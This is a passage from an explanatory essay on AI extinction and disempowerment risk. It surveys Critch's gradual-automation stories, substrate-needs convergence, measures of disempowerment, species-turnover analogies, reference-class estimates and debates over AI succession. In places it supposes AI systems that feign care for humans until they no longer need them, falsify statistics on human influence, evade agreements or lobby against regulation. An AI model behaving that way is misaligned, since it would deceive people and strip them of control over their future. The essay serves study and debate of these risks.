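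Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, companies automate managers before engineers, and in another they do the reverse. In some versions banks fall behind, and in others they automate too. The ending is the same each time because competition rewards faster production no matter who takes each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and gives the example of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others walk on and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front.

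The stories show that this kind of extinction is coherent, but not how likely it is. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimated a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and a further 50% chance of extinction through gradual automation. By these estimates, if humanity survived the first AGI systems, it would still have about a 77% chance of dying out through gradual automation (50 of the remaining 65 percentage points).

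That is a very high figure for a process that would leave people years to respond. Critch's main reason is that 1–10% of people would tolerate being replaced by AI, some because they think humanity doesn't deserve to survive, and that these people would gain power as the economy automated. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of AI developers, which are weak evidence about how people would act once their own families were in danger.

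### The conditions that machines need

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a stronger claim. They argue that any self-sufficient AGI would necessarily cause human extinction, even if its developers had given it good goals. Their name for the process is substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material that a system consists of. The argument has five steps:

1. Hardware wears out, so a self-sufficient AGI must run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that replace its parts.
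2. Parts and software vary, and variants whose effects on their surroundings help to produce more of them become more common.
3. Machines and bodies need different conditions. The chemistry of a human body works only within a narrow range of temperatures, while chips tolerate a wider range and their manufacture requires extreme heat.
4. No control system can detect and correct every effect that all these parts have on the world, so the effects it misses build up.
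5. The planet gradually moves outside the range in which people can live.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. If the argument is right, solving alignment would only delay extinction, because selection would continue regardless of what the AGI was trying to do.

The fourth step has attracted the most criticism. A capable system could stop selection by copying itself exactly, because selection requires variation. Computers already check copies with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If the code is 256 bits long, a random error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of going unnoticed. Copies of an AGI could also inspect one another and shut down any that had changed.

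Ellen replies that methods for catching flipped bits don't extend to subtler faults, such as unexpected interactions between automated factories. This is a fair point, because a checksum can only compare a copy with an original, and a system that learns or designs new machines has no original for what is new. A single AGI with no rivals wouldn't escape the problem, since selection can act on the parts of a system, as it does on cancer cells inside a body.

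Even if some errors escaped correction, they may not accumulate until everyone was dead. Chip factories constantly develop faults, which their staff and control systems correct. An AGI that wanted people to live could keep most of its industry on other planets, or shut itself down if it found no safe way to continue. A commenter on *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a later restatement of the argument, accepts that a very large system might converge in this way given enough time, but expects selection to be so weak, and error correction so good, that the effect might still be too small to measure when the Sun dies. Estimates range from under 500 years to billions of years, which suggests that nobody has worked out the rate. Without a rate, the argument does not establish that extinction is necessary.

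### Whether people would notice in time

Slow change gives people time to respond, and they have stopped slow poisoning before. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food, which damages mental health over years although no single meal has a noticeable effect. Regulators now test for it, and Critch and Russell want comparable oversight of algorithms.

Gradual disempowerment may be harder to notice because some of the early signs would be good. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise with automation, then collapse before machines can do every job. Voters judging by their pay would see no reason for alarm until late in the process. In Critch's story, American competition law doesn't help either, because its main test for companies is whether consumers benefit, and goods are cheaper than ever.

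Several researchers tried in 2026 to define what one would have to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). They count disempowerment as permanent only if the score is low and people have lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. The score doesn't measure how influence is divided among people, so a world in which a few people controlled everything might score well.

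*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal measure for one person who relies on an AI adviser. The disempowerment index at time t is

Dis_t = V_alone − E[V_t],

where V_alone is how well the person could have done at the start without the adviser, and E[V_t] is how well they can expect to do given how they now behave. Both use the person's original goals. Suppose someone could have scored 70 alone and scores 90 with a helpful adviser. The index is −20, so by this measure they have gained. But as the adviser's influence grows, what the person could secure while ignoring its messages may fall, say to 40. If the adviser then stopped being helpful and the person got only 40, the index would jump to 30. A low index can therefore conceal growing dependence.

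*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams were more productive but their work no longer reflected what their human members valued, important work could drift away from human values while people were still nominally doing it.

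None of this yet measures how much influence humanity has lost. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that armed forces might cede authority to AI before anyone detected the small losses of control that came first. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests that long-term studies might catch it early.

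Public resistance could also stop the decline in human influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. Mass unemployment might instead provoke strikes or a change of government while AI companies still needed workers and voters.

### Whether aligned AI would defend people

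If people could build AI systems that reliably served them, those systems might warn them about the danger and help them avoid it. A commenter on Critch's 2024 essay argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. They might disagree about whether they were heading towards it and which policies would prevent it. AI could help with both questions, and if the process took years, they would have time to use that help.

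Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that represent people's interests, among other measures, but they don't think aligning individual systems is enough. A company's AI can follow its instructions perfectly while the company is under pressure to cut people out. Critch adds that an obedient system might belong to someone who didn't care whether humanity survived.

Knowing the danger isn't always enough to prevent it. Fishing crews may understand that they are emptying the sea and still keep fishing, because another crew will catch whatever they leave. Good AI advice would help most if it made an agreement between competitors easier to negotiate and check. The objection also applies more strongly to extinction than to disempowerment, because almost everyone with power would want to prevent extinction, while some would gain from disempowerment.

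### Whether competition steers

The distinction between outcomes and environmental change depends on whether a danger counteracts what people do about it. Critch calls competitive pressure a control loop, and it works like one against a single firm or country. If a company keeps human managers for safety's sake, it makes decisions more slowly and loses customers, and an automated rival takes its place. Similarly, if a country limits automation, investment moves elsewhere. In one of Critch's stories, countries with strict rules either relax them or lose their importance.

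The speed of this correction depends on how much the rules slow growth. If a cautious country grows by 2% a year and its rival by 3%, the cautious country takes 71 years to fall to half its original size relative to the rival. If AI raises those rates to 15% and 30%, that takes less than six years, and the cautious country falls to a tenth of its original relative size after 19. A government that could once have tolerated slower growth might then fear for its security within one or two terms.

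Competition has this effect only when some competitors resist and others don't. If every country adopted and enforced the same limit, none could gain an advantage by automating faster, and the pressure would mostly disappear. A system that pursues a goal, as a chess program pursues a win, would instead search for a way around the agreement. Competition itself also involves no planning, so it doesn't hide early warnings or delay a harmful step until people are too weak to object.

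The competing companies and states do have foresight, however. Oil and tobacco companies, for example, spent years interfering with regulation. In the fastest of Critch's stories, automated organisations publish flattering news about themselves and give homeowners free cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. None of these organisations is trying to end humanity, but each works around the people who obstruct it. As such organisations became more capable, the absence of a single system in charge would make less difference to what happened to people.

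Competition among AI systems also differs from a hostile AGI in that it favours production rather than extinction. People die only if their land, water or air is worth more in other uses, or if pollution reaches them. Competition gives nobody a reason to hunt down remote survivors.

### Defences against each danger

Some defences would work well against one of these dangers and badly against the other.

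| Defence | Against competition without a plan | Against one AGI steering towards its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on automation in one country | Weak, because business moves elsewhere | Weak, because the AGI may be elsewhere or can move |
| The same limit everywhere, with inspections | Strong, because nobody gains by automating faster | Could stop people from building the AGI, but once built, it would look for ways round the limit |
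| Taxes on AI profits to support people | Useful while governments still answer to citizens | Little use if the AGI can take what it wants |
| Statistics on human influence | Useful, though companies may distort them | Unreliable, because the AGI could falsify them |
| Switching off one system | Little use, because a rival takes over its work | Ends the danger, if people can do it |
| Giving each system the goals its owner intends | Not enough alone | Prevents the danger if the owner wants people to survive |

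The absence of a plan matters most clearly for global agreements. They are hard to reach, but when no AI is plotting against them, the people who write them don't have to outwit anyone more intelligent than themselves. The agreements still have to hold while people are constantly tempted to break them. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more wealth people give up under a limit, the more they gain by evading it. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

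Critch's preferred remedy is to strengthen industries that exist to serve people, such as health care, farming and education, so that powerful businesses have a stake in keeping their customers alive. A commenter asked how people could maintain such a policy once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that humans must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. His remedy therefore has to start while people still have that power.

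One danger could also lead to the other. RAND's researchers thought an AI could not wipe out humanity unless it could keep running without people to maintain it. A production web would meet that condition, so companies competing for ordinary profits might build what a hostile AGI would otherwise have to build for itself.

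## Whether replacement by AI would be ordinary species turnover

Some people see the replacement of humans by AI as one more case of a more capable species displacing a less capable one. They may use the comparison to predict that AI will do to humans what humans did to mammoths, or to argue that this would be no great loss. A person can accept either claim without the other, for example by thinking that replacement is likely but would be terrible.

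### The gorilla problem

Gorillas and humans descend from a population of apes that lived millions of years ago. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do with African forests. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" once machines are far more intelligent than people.

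Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) develops the comparison into the "second species argument". It has four premises: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will be misaligned, and the systems will gain control of humanity's future. Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

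The comparison with gorillas is a better argument for AI takeover than for human extinction. Gorillas came second to humans and are endangered, but they are still alive, and mountain gorillas have increased to more than 1,000 because people protect them. Ngo's conclusion is also about control. The argument for extinction still requires premise 5 of the standard case, that nothing will lead the systems to spare humans.

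The argument also relies on a link between intelligence and dominance that hardly exists among other animals. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. He sums up the argument as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans," and still likes it as a quick way to convey the worry.

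AI Impacts also suggests that humans dominate because they store and share knowledge, not because individuals are clever. A person who grew up alone in a forest would have posed little threat to a mammoth. On this view, an AI system wouldn't gain much power just by being cleverer than one person. But AI systems learn from human writing, and a developer can copy what one system has learned to a million others faster than a parent can teach a child to read. If shared knowledge explains human dominance, AI could have the same advantage.

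### What humans did to large animals

Many of the world's largest mammals, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out between about 50,000 and 5,000 years ago. Biologists call such animals megafauna, a term that usually covers any species heavier than about 45 kilograms, including humans.

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review, attributes these extinctions to modern humans, who hunted large animals faster than they could reproduce. In places that no earlier human species had reached, every well-dated extinction happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Losses were severe there and more moderate in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived alongside human species for much longer.

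The climate was changing too, and researchers still dispute how much this contributed to the extinctions. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* explains that there are few direct dates for each species' disappearance, so it is often hard to tell whether a loss followed a change in climate or the arrival of people. The two causes could also have combined, if a changing climate left a species more vulnerable to hunters.

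Climate change alone is an unlikely explanation for the extinctions, because animals in the Americas had already survived many similar changes without major losses (*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*). Large species that escaped extinction also declined, and *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) associates their declines with the spread of *Homo sapiens* rather than with climate change.

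Hunters could eliminate a species without wanting it gone. Suppose a population of 100,000 large animals would grow by 2% a year if left alone, and hunters kill 3% a year. The population then shrinks by about 1% a year. It falls by about a quarter over a hunter's 30 adult years, which might look like a run of bad luck, but the last animal dies after about 1,150 years. A predator that relies on one kind of prey would starve before then, but people could live on smaller animals and plants and still kill a mammoth whenever they met one.

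Farmers later destroyed many more habitats, again without intending to cause extinctions. A capable species can therefore wipe out others as a side effect. RAND's researchers, by contrast, thought that the dangers they studied could end humanity only if an AI kept working towards human extinction. One reason for the difference is that humans, unlike mammoths, could work out what was killing them and organise a response.

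### What happened to the Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer comparison, because they made tools and ate much the same food as the people who replaced them. They appeared about 400,000 years ago and probably died out between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, a few thousand years after *Homo sapiens* spread across Eurasia. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the proposed causes into four groups, which can overlap: the weaknesses of small populations, environmental change, competition and interbreeding.

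The evidence supports more than one explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. According to *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia*, the area with a suitable climate had shrunk by the time they disappeared. But it had been about as small around 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived both times. One difference the last time was that *Homo sapiens* was present.

Neanderthals may also have been vulnerable before modern humans arrived. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces most late European Neanderthals to a single expansion from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago. This left them genetically very similar, and so less able to evolve when conditions changed.

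Researchers haven't confirmed that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* fought. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* suggests that the mere presence of *Homo sapiens* may have kept Neanderthals out of the best places to live. Ecologists have long held that two species with exactly the same needs can't share a place indefinitely. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* adds that how long they can coexist depends partly on how much food there is, and that the extinctions after *Homo sapiens* arrived were faster in some places than in others.

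If interbreeding absorbed many Neanderthals, part of their disappearance was pseudoextinction, in which a species disappears but its lineage continues. Many people alive today have Neanderthal ancestors. Humans can't interbreed with software, but some people hope that humans and machines will merge. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called a merger "probably our best-case scenario", because he expects conflict between two species that both want to be dominant. Whether a person who had merged with a machine would still be human depends on the definition of "human", which the Neanderthal case doesn't settle.

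### Turning the history into a probability

One way to use this history is to place the arrival of AGI in a reference class, a set of similar past events, and ask how often those events led to extinction. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this for several classes. It gives the most weight to the emergence of a species much more intelligent than those before it.

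The calculation starts with the share of other species that died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape that has caused an extinction. Dividing that share by eight gives an average for great apes, and dividing it by about 450 gives one for primates. The figures for genera, which are groups of related species, use four great ape genera and 72 primate genera instead.

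| What humans affected | Share lost | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| All mammal species (projected loss within 100 years) | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

The same class includes mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, but each new plant-eater had no effect.

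Human-caused extinctions took thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff also had to decide how quickly an AGI would have a comparable effect. An AGI would cause almost no extinctions in 50 years if it acted at the speed of a biological species, but 50 years would be enough for the full effect if time is measured by the amount of computation. The final figures combine both assumptions.

For this class, the estimated chance of human extinction within 50 years averages 6.7%. The geometric mean, which gives very low estimates much more influence, is 0.5%. Across all the classes, the estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means between about 0.03% and 4%. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control are much higher, with means between 16% and 26%. Like the gorilla problem, these figures suggest a loss of control more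 than extinction.

Freitas-Groff offers these figures as a rough starting point that people should adjust. The results depend heavily on the division by eight, which assumes a one-in-eight chance that AGI would affect other species as humans did, and no danger otherwise. Someone who put that chance at four in five would get 40% from the megafauna figure instead of 6.25%. But humans live on every continent and can study what threatens them, which suggests a lower figure than the one for mammoths.

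Using other human species as the reference class doesn't settle the matter either. By an informal count, *Homo sapiens* may have driven one of about 18 other species in its genus, or about 6%, to extinction. That species is the Neanderthals, whose disappearance remains unexplained. Reference classes make such judgements explicit, but people still have to decide which past event AGI would resemble.

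### Whether AI fits the pattern

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), use the history of extinction to argue against the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species died out, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

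Richards and colleagues argue that when one species drives another extinct, it does so in one of three ways: by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by altering the climate or habitat. They say none of these applies to AI "as it stands", because people supply its energy and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build. They think a superintelligence would recognise that it needed humans, as humans need the plants that make oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity. They expect the relationship to benefit both sides.

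Much of this depends on the words "as it stands". Richards and colleagues accept that if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories ran entirely without people, a superintelligence might decide that humans were superfluous and kill them. They add that full automation is a long way off, because robotics advances more slowly than software, and that people could intervene at each major step towards it.

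Checkpoints protect people only if they are willing to stop at them, and the companies in Critch's production web pass every one because nobody wants to fall behind. Critics of the essay also replied that the danger would remain whether automation took 15 years or 150, and that a system that still needed people could pretend to care about them until it no longer needed them. Richards and colleagues propose countering manipulation by AI with education and software, as companies do with phishing, but this would probably work better against today's scams than against a superintelligence.

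Dependence also gives less protection than the comparison with oxygen suggests. People need plants, but they have cleared a great deal of forest because they don't need any particular forest. An AGI that relied on human technicians might need only a few million of the world's eight billion people.

The Devonian example shows that causing a mass extinction doesn't require intelligence, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only intelligence matters. But it is hardly reassuring, because the plants had no aims and no conflict with the animals that died. They changed the air just by growing, much as expanding industry might change the climate. The essay is most convincing about AI that people still power, repair and house. It gives much less reason for confidence about AI that can do these things for itself.

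### How AI differs from a new species

People choose what AI systems learn, test how they behave and can decline to build them, whereas mammoths had no part in making humans. No other species has had this much influence over a potential rival, which is probably the best reason to doubt that AI will displace humans as humans displaced other species. But this influence depends on how well the training works. People also give AI systems money, work and access to computers because they expect to benefit, while most wild animals avoid humans.

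AI might compete with people for fewer resources than earlier human rivals did. Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same animals in the same valleys, but machines don't eat and could do much of their work in deserts or in space. However, modern humans needed breathable air, fresh water and living plants, which limited how far they could change the places they took over. An AGI would need none of these, and it might even work better in an atmosphere without oxygen, which corrodes metal.

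An AGI could also foresee the effects of its actions. The people who hunted mammoths probably could not have known that the species was disappearing across a whole continent. Modern people can know when a species is disappearing, and they have sometimes changed their behavior in response, as they did with mountain gorillas. An AGI with some concern for humans could use its foresight in the same way, while one with no such concern could use it to deal with human resistance in advance.

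The speed of change also matters. African animals lived alongside human hunters whose skills improved over hundreds of thousands of years. American and Australian animals met skilled hunters suddenly, and far more of those animals died out. AI companies release new systems every few months, so people may be closer to the position of the American and Australian animals, although people can see the change coming.

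*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* cites Africa's milder losses and dogs' partnership with people as reasons for some hope. Dogs have done better than wolves, which people exterminated across much of their range. But people decide where dogs live and which ones breed, so the example gives more reason to hope that humans would survive alongside AI than that they would stay in control.

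### The case for accepting AI successors

Even if we could reliably forecast that AI will replace humans, we would still have to judge whether that would be bad. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought people should welcome it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, and he later wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

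Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, also argues that humanity should prepare for succession to AI rather than resist it. He thinks succession is inevitable because no single body governs the world, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power over time.

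The best case for accepting replacement by AI doesn't require anyone to be killed. Every generation gives way to the next, and many people accept this because their children will carry on what they care about. Much of what they hope to pass on, such as knowledge, art and kindness, isn't in their genes, and adoptive parents are no less parents than biological ones. If AI systems had rich experiences, cared about one another and valued what humans had made, it would be hard to justify denying them a future just because they ran on silicon.

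Such successors might also survive disasters that would kill humans, and live in places humans never could, so there might be far more good lives in total. People alive today could meanwhile finish their lives in comfort and have children if they wanted to.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By that definition, AI could replace every member of *Homo sapiens* without human extinction. People who agree that humanity must not go extinct can therefore still want very different futures.

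### Replies to the case for succession

An appeal to evolution adds little to the argument. Smallpox was natural, and people were right to eradicate it. Human extinction this century would also be unusual by natural standards. A mammal species has about a 1 in 5,600 chance of dying out in a given century, even at the highest background rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite.

Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable has a similar weakness. Everyone dies eventually, but doctors still treat patients, because it matters when and how people die. A handover that people chose after centuries of study would be very different from one that happened within ten years because companies were competing. The objections to the second species argument also apply to his last step, that the most intelligent agents gain power.

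The comparison with children assumes that the successors would have experiences, which parents don't doubt about their children. Bostrom's system that calculates digits of pi could be highly intelligent and feel nothing, and a civilisation of such systems might contain no one who enjoyed it. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and a system that learned from human writing could describe feelings whether or not it had them. If people let machines replace them in the mistaken belief that the machines were conscious, they might have no way to correct the mistake.

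Even conscious AI systems might value nothing that people recognise as worthwhile. The strongest argument for AI succeeding humans is about systems that are kind and curious, but a misaligned AGI could be neither. Anyone who hopes for a worthy successor therefore has almost as much reason to worry about alignment as someone who wants humans to survive.

Comparing AGI to humanity's children also doesn't justify a violent takeover, since children don't normally inherit by killing their parents. If an AGI killed eight billion people who wanted to live, its merits wouldn't excuse the killing, just as a conqueror's fine music doesn't excuse a massacre. Moravec and Sutton don't call for killing anyone, but if people stopped resisting succession by AI, they might lose the power to insist that it be peaceful.

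Finally, people are deciding whether this succession happens. No one chose for *Homo sapiens* to evolve, and early hunters couldn't have foreseen what they would do to the world's large animals. AI developers have had explicit warnings. A March 2023 open letter, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A company that went ahead and caused human extinction would be responsible for it in a way no species has been responsible for displacing another. It would also have made the choice for billions of people who never agreed to it.

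### Going extinct and being extinct

Whether a peaceful succession would be bad depends on what makes extinction bad. In examining this question for the case of a misaligned superintelligence, the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which people disappear, from being extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about whether the state afterwards would be bad.

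On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. If a superintelligence killed everyone, that would be the worst possible catastrophe because no other could have a higher death toll. If it instead persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to have no children, and the last person died peacefully 120 years later, nothing bad would have happened. An instant and painless death for everyone is a harder case because its badness depends on whether death harms someone who never feels it coming.

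Torres holds a qualified equivalence view but still thinks people have very strong reasons to prevent extinction. Dying out could also involve a kind of suffering that other disasters don't, because people who knew they were the last could not take comfort in the thought that others would carry on.

Further-loss views count the absence of humanity as an additional harm. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only the death of everyone ends the whole human future. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how large that future might be. If five billion people were alive at any time, each lived for 100 years, and humanity lasted another ten million years, the number of future people would be

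5,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 / 100 = 500 trillion,

or 62,500 for every person alive today. Other philosophers point to different losses, such as unfinished science, art that nobody will see again, and the only beings known to be capable of moral choice. On these views, even voluntary extinction could be a tragedy. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

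Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better. Some believe life involves too much suffering to be worthwhile, and others want to end the damage humans do to other species. Most still oppose killing. The philosopher David Benatar accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children, so he would condemn a superintelligence that murdered everyone, even though he would prefer the empty world that followed.

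For an equivalence theorist, no quality of the AI successors can make up for mistreating living people, and a peaceful handover doesn't need to be justified by what follows it. For a further-loss theorist, what the successors are like matters a great deal, because a thriving conscious civilisation might preserve most of the value that human extinction would otherwise destroy, while unconscious machines might preserve almost none.

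Someone who only adds up good lives could conclude that 500 trillion happy AI lives would outweigh the murder of eight billion people. Many further-loss theorists would reject that conclusion, but they would need a separate principle against killing. Pro-extinctionists would have their own reasons to object to many AI successors. AIs that could suffer might bring back the misery that human extinction was supposed to end, and an AGI that covered the Earth with factories would leave no wildlife to benefit from humanity's absence.
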